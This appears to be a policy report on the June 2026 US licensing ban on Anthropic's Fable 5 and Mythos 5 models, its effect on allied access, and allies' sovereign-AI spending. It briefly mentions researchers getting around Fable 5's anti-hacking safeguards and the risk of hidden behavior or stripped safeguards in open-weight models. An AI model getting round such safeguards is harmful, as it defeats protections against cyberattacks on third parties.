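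Early access to such a model is worth more than a head start with an ordinary product. A bank can use the model to repair flaws that nobody else knows about, and an intelligence agency can use the same flaws to break into another country's systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that US agencies, including the National Security Agency, tested Mythos for both cyber defense and digital espionage. In one government test, Mythos found flaws in classified US systems within hours. Such gains convert easily into military strength, so if k is above zero anywhere among allies, it should be here.

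Britain's government was one of only a few foreign governments that could evaluate Mythos at first. Its AI Security Institute published an evaluation of the model's hacking ability, which the Cato Institute (2026) cites in explaining why Mythos attracted so much attention. EU institutions openly demanded access and did not get it. At this stage Anthropic chose its own partners, so the EU's exclusion was not clearly American policy.

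On June 2 Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes several weeks of "close collaboration" beforehand with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. The *Financial Times* named 14 of the countries, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India, adds 15 other countries* (2026). Twelve had been on the favored list in Biden's diffusion rule, and the other two were Switzerland and India. Britain was not among the 14, presumably because it already had access.

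The organizations reportedly included NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. The two chipmakers are Micron's main competitors, so an American government that wanted to hold back allied industry would have had reason to object to helping them. There is no sign that the US government objected.

Each invited organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Two weeks later, no European bank had the model and the EU was still asking for it, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

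### Eighteen days in June

Also on June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of the strongest new models. Developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it. The order stated that it did not create mandatory licensing.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use for hacking, and Anthropic sold it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

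Within three days the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of those safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

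The requirement applied to a German engineer on a work visa in California, an American working in Berlin and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans in the United States could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic shut off both for everyone that evening because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its older models stayed available.

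One department imposed the ban in a letter to one company, ten days after the executive order, which had a different purpose. The National and some other news outlets instead wrote that President Trump had ordered the ban. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures, treats the letter and the order as separate measures.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 18, members of Congress wrote to the department, asking in particular how the new use of export controls would affect American competitiveness. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on June 23 over the loss of access.

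Lutnick partly relented on June 26 in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time." According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the exemption went to major US companies and government agencies.

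Access therefore now depended on a person's employer instead of their nationality. A French engineer could use Mythos 5 at an American company on the list but not at a French bank.

That same day OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, after the administration asked it to limit a planned general release. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default." The administration approved a broad release on July 8.

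The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings when safeguards failed and computing power for official testing.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Customers worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
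| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | US organizations on the government's list |
| From July 1 | Customers worldwide | The same US organizations, with other partners to follow |

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a license for a particular item. The bureau had sent such notices to Nvidia about chips for China, but HSF Kramer found that the agency had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Even the diffusion rule had not covered the use of a model over the internet.

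Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country and did not say which intelligence uses the models would serve. The other provision, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

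Neither provision settles whether anything leaves the country when someone in Toronto sends a question to a model running in Virginia. The user receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. For a foreigner inside the United States, the government has to rely on the US rule on "deemed exports", which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country.

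But the technology has to be released to the person, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The government's best reply is probably that a rival could use any foreign account for distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this.

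The law review essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can, with slow and difficult work, reconstruct something like the original code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rules do not treat sharing the program as releasing that code. If the possibility of such copying is not enough for ordinary software, it is hard to see why it should be enough for an AI model. The Commerce Department lifted its controls a week after Legion sued, when its use of the law was still novel and uncertain.

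Using an "is informed" notice also meant that the State Department, which would normally raise the effect on allies, had no formal part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that the June letter had no interagency review.

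### Evian and Ankara

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the letter. At the opening dinner, delegates discussed with American officials, mainly Lutnick, a trusted-partner scheme under which Washington would exempt a limited number of partners from the ban. Reuters' sources said the partners might be countries or companies. The difference matters a good deal to an ally such as France, because its government could decide which French banks needed the model most if the country were the partner, whereas American officials would choose among the banks if the partners were companies.

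At a working lunch on June 17, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that sharing was in the "mutual interest" of both sides because their financial systems are interconnected. A successful attack on a European bank could cause losses at American ones, so better defenses in Europe would also protect the United States. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology should be available to all countries but that Europe also had to catch up. French President Emmanuel Macron, who had criticized the ban, met separately with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

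Canada had a direct interest too. Prime Minister Mark Carney's government was already seeking closer ties with other countries, and Legion said in its lawsuit that its Canadian teams had lost a tool they relied on.

Supporters of the scheme told reporters that trusted partners should exchange innovations if Washington did not want China to catch up with American and European technology. They appealed to American concern about China's relative gains, much as the Commission had appealed to American profits when it objected to the diffusion rule. None of these leaders asked the United States to use its own models less or publicly complained that American companies would be better protected than European ones.

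The summit produced no agreement on access. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) notes that the leaders also did not address many countries' wish to control how American and Chinese digital products are used on their territory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind apparently supported equitable access for other countries. Governments seeking access would have welcomed that support, though all three companies also have a commercial interest in selling their products more widely.

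The Emirates wanted a say in the decision as well as access to the models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*) that partners should take part in the process and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed." The EU's trade commissioner later used almost the same words about chipmaking tools. Both objected to who was making the decision, although their relations with Washington are very different.

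By the time NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, Fable 5 was back on sale, but most of Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Access to the models barely featured in the official program. Stanciuc describes allies as frustrated by Washington's swings between export controls and wider access. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies can use every AI capability their adversaries can, provided they move first. By that argument, a three-month wait for the best tool for finding flaws is a serious disadvantage, even if every ally eventually gets it.

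The EU had expected Washington to ask for something in return, or at least wanted to rule that out. On July 1, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU hoped to step up its talks with Anthropic and already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A delegation was in the United States to arrange talks on technology, including frontier models. Regnier added that Europe's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation."

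### What became of the trusted partners

The phrase "trusted partners" stayed in use through the summer, but it came to describe organizations that American officials had approved rather than allied countries. The June 2 executive order used it for companies that could try a new model before its public release, and Lutnick used it for the organizations on his June 26 list.

Until July, Anthropic and OpenAI had largely chosen who received their restricted models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people who said the administration had started making the choice itself. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

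The administration completed its review framework in early August but did not publish it. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. In September companies were eager to join the trusted-partner program, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported confusion about it outside the administration. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said that the framework was still secret and that it was unclear whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No list of trusted countries appears to have become public by early December.

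The EU eventually got access through Anthropic. On September 10 Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. He attributed the access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic." Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) measures the delay from the model's release to selected partners in June. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

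| Ally, partner or organization | Publicly known access to the Mythos models |
|---|---|
| Britain | Its evaluators were among the first to examine Mythos Preview |
| Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden | Anthropic reportedly invited organizations there on June 2 |
| India and Switzerland | The same |
| NATO | Reportedly among the organizations invited on June 2 |
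| European Union | ENISA, reportedly invited on June 2, was testing Mythos 5 by September 10 |
| Saudi Arabia and the Emirates | Not among the countries named in June |

The table records invitations more reliably than actual use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the new participants. On June 30, the company was still working with the US government on access for its foreign partners. An ally that wants Mythos 5 needs an invitation from Anthropic and must meet the company's security requirements. It probably also needs consent from the US government, which can later withdraw it.

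ENISA's access is also narrower than European governments had wanted. An agency that tests a model can warn others what attackers may soon be able to do, but it cannot check the software of every European bank, power company and hospital. Those organizations would have to use the model themselves to do that.

For most work, however, a German company can again buy about the same AI as an American one. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on July 1, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's successor as available to individuals, companies and developers at a lower price than the previous version. Allies still have unequal access to specialized hacking ability and to models that developers have not yet released.

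### The case for leakage

If Washington wanted to deny Fable 5 to Europeans but not to Americans, the June letter was a poor way to do it. The letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes to separate its users by nationality, which the company could not do, so American customers lost the model too. A few weeks' notice would have allowed Anthropic to build the necessary checks. HSF Kramer notes that the company updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship. But the Commerce Department lifted the ban rather than wait until Anthropic could apply it only to foreigners.

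The settlement also fits a security concern. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised closer cooperation on testing, and Europeans got Fable 5 back on the same day as Americans. No ally paid anything or accepted a smaller share, so the settlement would not have reassured a government worried about Europe's gain.

The legal provision Lutnick cited concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and his second letter mentioned diversion. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, so his bureau had good reason to doubt that banning only users in China would work. Opening an account through a company in Paris is much easier than shipping a server to China.

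The weak point in the case for the ban is that it may have kept little from China. Anthropic reported that weaker models already available, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do what had alarmed officials. But officials had to decide quickly and may have feared that the failure they knew about was a sign of worse ones.

### The case for staying ahead of allies

The better evidence for a wish to stay ahead comes from the two weeks after the first letter. Officials had no time to sort allies from rivals on June 12, but by June 26 they had had two weeks, and European leaders had raised the matter with Lutnick in person. The exemption still went to American organizations, although Anthropic had already drawn up a list of foreign organizations after working with the government, and Britain's institute had helped to test Fable 5.

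The United States wrote exemptions for allies into its 2024 rule on chipmaking tools and into the diffusion rule, so the absence of any allied government from this list is striking. Espionage would provide a motive, because American agencies could use a flaw that only they know about to break into a friendly government's network as well as a hostile one's.

Senior officials also described the outcome in national terms. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes Lutnick saying his office's work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI." The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spoke of a "foundation of America First." Trump said in an interview around that time that "we are leading everybody by a lot."

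These statements are weaker evidence than they seem. American officials usually talk about leadership in AI with China in mind, and Trump went on to warn that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially." Someone who feared European competition would have little reason to give that warning. Worry about leakage would also lead Washington to favor American organizations, which it can inspect most easily.

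An example with invented numbers shows why the June 26 list fits both explanations. Suppose that letting an allied bank use Mythos 5 is worth 6 to the ally and 2 to the United States, which gains from Anthropic's revenue and from fewer attacks spreading to American banks. With a sensitivity of k, the American utility is 2 − 4k, so Washington refuses if k is above 0.5.

Now suppose that k is zero but there is a 5% chance that an attacker will reach the model through the bank and do 60 worth of damage to the United States. The expected loss of 3 is more than the gain of 2, so Washington refuses again.

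The two cases differ in how the government responds to better security at the bank. If the chance of a break-in falls to 1%, the expected loss falls to 0.6, and a government that only fears leakage agrees because it now gains 1.4. A government with k above 0.5 still refuses, because the ally's gain is unchanged.

ENISA's access in September looks more like a response to better assurances, since the EU made no visible concession for it. Mythos 5 was three months old by then, and a government protecting its lead might also share a model once it had a newer one. But ENISA already had GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's latest models, so Europe was not receiving only older models. The main remaining evidence that Washington wanted to stay ahead is the delay itself. ENISA waited eleven weeks longer than the American organizations on Lutnick's list, and nobody in Washington has publicly explained why.

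### Two explanations that do not involve allies

The letter may have singled out foreigners only because of the legal powers available. The Commerce Department can require licenses for exports, but Congress has not given it a general power to block the release of an AI model inside the United States, and the president's order had just disclaimed any such power. An official who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn from everyone because people might misuse it would still have had to write the letter as a restriction on foreigners.

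The treatment of GPT-5.6 supports this view. OpenAI cooperated, so the government did not need export law. The resulting limit did not depend on nationality, and most Americans had to wait for GPT-5.6 along with everyone else.

The Trump administration's feud with Anthropic may also have contributed to the ban. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Trump called it "radical left" and "woke" around the time of the ban. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the security concern went beyond one company, though the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request of OpenAI.

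Whichever explanation is right, allies lost access and learned that they could lose it again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that removing America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from foreign use undercut the program for exporting American AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the ban strengthened existing ambitions for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can keep using without another government's consent. A discount or a share of Anthropic's profits would not have addressed allies' fear of being cut off again.

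Rasser proposes a US agency with legal authority to review frontier models, and eventually mutual recognition between it and its allied counterparts. Britain's institute could then help decide what happens to a model, instead of testing it and leaving the decision to Washington. The extra testers would help a government worried about unsafe models, because they might find failures that its own testers had missed. They would be much less useful to a government trying to keep its allies behind, since each tester would have to receive the newest models early.

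## How allies have tried to reduce their dependence on US AI

Allied governments were already funding their own AI projects in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's newest models for 18 days. The ban strengthened the case for these projects, but nearly all of them still run on American chips.

### What allies are building

The European Union has the most ambitious data center plan. On July 30, 2026, it invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories," where European companies and researchers could train and run models. Four would have at least 75,000 AI processors each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), for a total of at least 600,000. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI already has about 550,000 at a single site, Colossus 2.

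Most of the €30 billion planned for the EU's AI gigafactories is not yet certain. Private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion. The EU could contribute up to €5 billion, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026), and national governments would have to at least match it. So far the EU has committed only €1 billion, and the rest of its share depends on a budget starting in 2028 that its members are still negotiating. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that public money will buy computing time once a site is running, so investors have to pay for construction first.

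In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that nobody had bid in the EU's tender for AI gigafactories and that Brussels had moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3. Companies often wait until the last days of a tender, so the lack of bids alone meant little. But in early November EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU supercomputing body in charge, extended the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to February 4, 2027, to give governments time to approve their share of the money. The original plan was to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, so the first are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

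EU leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI in Dublin on November 13. Xinhua reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe's wider technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more, nearly 17 times the gigafactory budget. The money would come from private investors and the next EU budget, and would pay for needs including computing power and leading European models, according to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). Von der Leyen promised a financing proposal, but the leaders did not commit the money at the meeting.

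Europe's best-known AI developer is Mistral. ASML bought about 11% of the company in 2025. In October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, according to The Next Web. McNeil (2026) notes in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that Mistral runs one of the EU's largest AI data centers but has not kept pace with OpenAI or China's DeepSeek. The data center uses Nvidia chips.

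South Korea has gone furthest in insisting on models of its own. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete for public money and computing power. The goal was to reach 95% of the performance of leading foreign models, and each team had to train its model from scratch. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver, one of the favorites, because its model used a component that China's Alibaba had trained.

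Japan has promised over 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) in public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. Much of that is for Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that plans to start mass-producing advanced chips in Hokkaido in 2027. In December 2024, Canada set aside C$2 billion for computing power. One of its first grants, of up to C$240 million, helped the Canadian developer Cohere buy capacity in a data center built by the American company CoreWeave.

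Britain plans to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Woodward and Rogoyski report that capacity grew about tenfold in the first year, mostly through the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. But Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws at least 25 times as much. A group of British companies is using Isambard-AI to train an open-weight national model, due in late 2026.

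| | Main public commitments | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €10 billion planned for gigafactories, with €1 billion of EU money firm | Mainly American |
| Britain | £2 billion for public computing, £500 million to back British companies, £750 million for a supercomputer in 2030 | Nvidia in Isambard-AI |
| South Korea | About 530 billion won ($380 million) for the model contest | Nvidia for training, some Korean chips for running models |
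| Japan | Over 10 trillion yen for chips and AI | Nvidia, with Rapidus to follow |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing power | Mainly Nvidia |

The gigafactories may buy hardware from any friendly country. CDE Almería (2026), a university center that publishes documents on the EU, notes that the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, following up on the EU's trade deal with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of the projects have a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners are American. According to the index, a country that builds data centers to escape American cloud companies mostly becomes dependent on another part of the American supply chain.

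### What independence costs at each layer

Depending on US chips leaves allies less exposed to a sudden cutoff than depending on US AI services. Washington can end an American company's service abroad within hours, as it did in June, but chips already installed usually keep working for several years. The cost of independence varies greatly from one layer of AI technology to another.

| Layer | What a country needs | Approximate cost |
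|---|---|---|
| Chips | A designer, a factory, and machines from several countries | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Data centers | A site with 100,000 processors | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| Running models | Stored weights and enough servers for essential work | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Training models | A frontier model of its own | Hundreds of millions of dollars now, $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027 |

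The last three figures are from Woodward and Rogoyski. The chipmaker Rapidus has estimated that it needs about 5 trillion yen, or over $30 billion, just to reach mass production. Even then, Japan would still depend on ASML's machines.

The data center figure now looks low. The Commission expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion ($4.6 billion to $5.7 billion at July's exchange rate), although four of the seven may have only 75,000 processors each. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300s needs about 200 megawatts, which would cost $10 billion to $12 billion at Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, all 600,000 processors would cost $60 billion to $72 billion, about twice the budget. Huang was selling the chips, so his figure may be high, but Europe will probably have to buy cheaper processors or find more money.

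The estimate for running models is more plausible. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, recommends at least 64 processors for serving Kimi K3, the large open-weight model it released in July 2026. A rack of 72 GB300s costs roughly $4 million, so $100 million would buy about 25 racks, not counting buildings and electricity. That could serve ministries, hospitals and power companies in an emergency, but not a whole economy.

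Newer evidence suggests that the final training run is a smaller obstacle than Woodward and Rogoyski's figures imply. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 chip running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A site with 100,000 of them could do 10^26 operations in about 29 days, at a cost of about $140 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour.

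So even one gigafactory could supply the computing power for such a run, but not the methods that made those Claude models so good for their size. Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress to better algorithms, which companies find by running many experiments that also use computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that money alone does not buy the leading laboratories' accumulated knowledge.

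Followers should be able to build last year's model cheaply, since one estimate is that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a factor of about six a year. At that faster rate, a follower can match an old model sooner, but a leader that keeps its methods secret can also move further ahead.

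Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries should give up on training frontier models and combine several cheaper protections. Governments should negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models on servers they control, and share larger facilities with their neighbors. Important organizations should have two suppliers, preferably one under American and one under Chinese jurisdiction, plus an open-weight model that they regularly practice switching to. They also recommend steady spending on skilled people and ordinary computer security, because most intrusions still exploit basic failings. Few allied governments would accept a Chinese supplier for sensitive work.

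### Open-weight models as insurance

Once a government has downloaded a model's weights, no foreign government can switch the model off. Models with downloadable weights, called open-weight models, have improved quickly. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

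These are averages over many tests, and the gap is wider in cybersecurity, the area that made Washington restrict Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking ability, published in July. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20. It got through an entire simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A hospital that relied on an open-weight model would have a useful tool for routine checks but would miss flaws that a better-equipped attacker could find.

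The insurance also depends on Beijing continuing to allow new releases. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights today, a stored copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would still work, but in a year it would be about 15 months behind instead of three.

Using an AI service hosted in China sends data there, but running a downloaded Chinese model does not in itself do so. However, nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behavior, which matters most if the model can change files or operate equipment. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and attackers can download the same model.

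Relying on Chinese open-weight models also carries a political risk. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on these models, a group of small technology companies wrote to US officials to object. The group accepted stricter rules for models that a company in China operates, but not for published weights that an American company runs itself. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral also signed a statement defending open weights. If Washington did impose limits and required allies to follow them as a condition for buying chips, a country might have to choose between its main supply of chips and its backup models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the models and the servers to run them, because access to a download site can end as suddenly as access to a model.

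Ergo and Mistral's models avoid most of this trouble. Washington could restrict future versions of Ergo, but it could not recall copies that Europeans already have. By Raschka's figures, Ergo is about three months further behind than Kimi, which many governments would consider a minor drawback if it let them avoid Chinese technology.

### Is this another Galileo?

Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel between AI and Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS. In December 2001 the US deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to NATO defense ministers to object to Galileo, partly because its signals might overlap with those of the American military, in which case the United States could not jam Galileo in a war without jamming its own signals. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that month that Europe risked becoming a technological and economic vassal. EU transport ministers approved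 the project in March 2002.

The United States and Europe settled the signal dispute in 2004. Europe agreed to separate its signals from the American military ones, and both agreed to make their civilian signals work together. Washington's objection had been about security, so the agreement was enough to end its opposition, even though European companies still stood to gain from the project.

Europe expected private investors to pay two-thirds of the cost of deploying the Galileo satellites, the same share as in the gigafactory plan. The investors would not accept the risk, negotiations collapsed in 2007, and the EU had to pay instead. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, more than 14 years after approval.

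A delay like Galileo's would do far more damage in AI. Galileo gave users roughly what they needed from GPS, and phones that receive both systems can find their position more reliably. An AI model that took 14 years to build would be worthless when it arrived, and even one that is a year late has few uses for a customer who can still buy the best model.

Europe also controlled more of what it needed for Galileo than it does for AI. Its own companies built the satellites, although it paid the American company SpaceX to launch four of them in 2024 because its new rocket was late. No American company could have switched those satellites off once they were in orbit. American chips in a European data center offer similar protection, but they become obsolete sooner than satellites, and replacing them requires new export permission if the US government has changed its rules.

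An ally that loses access to a shared system may not build its own if doing so is expensive and another acceptable supplier is available. After Brexit, the EU excluded Britain from parts of the secure work on Galileo, a satellite navigation system that Britain had helped to pay for. The British government began designing a replacement in 2018 but abandoned the idea in 2020, partly because it was expected to cost £3 billion to £5 billion. Britain could still use the American military GPS signal.

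Galileo is more comparable to the cheaper layers of AI than to a frontier model. A reserve of servers and stored models has a fairly fixed purpose and a cost that a government can plan for. A European frontier model would have to improve continually to stay at the frontier.

### Leicht's critique and the replies

The policy researcher Anton Leicht considers the desire for sovereignty a misjudged reflex. As Schwab and colleagues summarize his argument, middle powers without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption but receive few of its gains, and pursuing sovereignty leaves them on a "permanent periphery." He thinks they should focus on how people and companies use AI, where governments still have influence.

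A government that spends €5 billion on a second-rate copy of an American model cannot spend that money on helping companies adopt the original. Woodward and Rogoyski accept much of this argument, citing the Tony Blair Institute's view that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI. But they do not accept that dependence is safe. Their reserve of servers costs a small fraction of what a gigafactory does, so a country can afford it and still focus on adoption.

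Another argument for a fallback is that it improves the terms of the main deal even if nobody uses it. Suppose access to American models is worth 10 a year to Europe. If Europe has no alternative, Washington can demand concessions worth up to 10 before Europe would rather go without. With an open-weight model worth 6 running on its own servers, Europe would give up no more than 4. A fallback that costs 2 a year might be worth buying purely as a bargaining tool. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia accepted limits on their dealings with Chinese companies partly because they had no equivalent alternative to American chips.

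Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, argued at the G7 summit in June that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the first, so that China would not hold second place, according to Newsday. Cohere would benefit from such a policy, and carrying it out would take far more money than Canada has offered.

Schwab and colleagues respond to only part of Leicht's argument. They accept that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind American laboratories, but think those countries can build the testing and reporting systems that any treaty would need. That would give them some influence over how others develop AI but would not protect them from losing access to a model.

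Leicht's critique is a serious objection to spending much of €500 billion on trying to match American laboratories, especially if Europe lacks their methods. It has little force against British servers running an open-weight model, which are meant to keep hospitals working during a cut-off rather than to bring Britain to the frontier.

### Fear of a cut-off or fear of falling behind?

The fear of falling behind and the fear of being cut off both lead governments to build data centers and support domestic developers. The European Commission expressed both in a report it presented to the European Parliament in June, which McNeil quotes. The report said that reliance on US providers would work "to the detriment of European service providers" and also carry "risks to service continuity." President Macron linked the two fears when he promised more money for French AI so that France would not be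 left behind if international cooperation failed.

The details of the projects are more informative, because the two fears should lead to different choices.

| Choice | If the main fear is a cut-off | If the main fear is falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign open-weight models | Store and run them | Prefer domestic models, even weaker ones |
| Spare servers | Pay for some to stand idle | Keep them all busy earning money |
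| A credible US guarantee of access | Spend less on alternatives | Keep spending |

Britain's program is closer to the middle column, since it is buying the ability to run and test models and does not claim in its official documents that it will match the frontier. South Korea's fits the right-hand column better. Naver's use of an Alibaba component would not have let Washington switch off Naver's model, so fear of an American cut-off does not explain Naver's elimination. A wish for Korean expertise explains it well, although worry about Chinese technology may have contributed.

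The EU's plan guarantees public buyers a share of computing time, which would be valuable if the US cut off access. But Open Future found that the tender lets large American cloud companies become major early customers, and that the services they run at the sites may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. A government preparing mainly for an American cut-off would be reluctant to grant that exemption. The EU probably offers these terms because investors want reliable customers.

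EuroHPC JU also expects the sites to be in at least seven countries, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Spreading them out protects against a local power failure but makes it harder to train one very large model. It also gives more governments construction work and a data center to show voters, so domestic politics probably matters as much as either fear.

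The Commission proposed the gigafactories in February 2025, 16 months before the June 2026 ban, so the ban cannot have been the original reason. But the proposal came only a month after the US diffusion rule had limited chip sales to 17 EU members, so the timing does not settle whether US restrictions prompted it. The EU did not quickly commit more money after the ban, and its firm commitment was still €1 billion in the autumn.

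A government can have either fear even if k, the weight it gives to gaps in gains, is zero, and Europe's spending suggests that its k is low. By Huang's figures, Nvidia receives 58% to 70% of what a data center costs. If American chipmakers received a similar share of the gigafactory budget, they would get between €17 billion and €21 billion. A government that badly wanted to narrow the gap with the United States would hesitate to send American companies more than half of that budget.

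A binding US promise of access would better test whether fear of a cut-off is the main reason for European spending on rivals to OpenAI and Anthropic. If Europe had such a promise and still spent heavily, that fear could not be the main reason. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. The US government has not publicly offered such a promise, and after June it might have trouble making European governments believe one.

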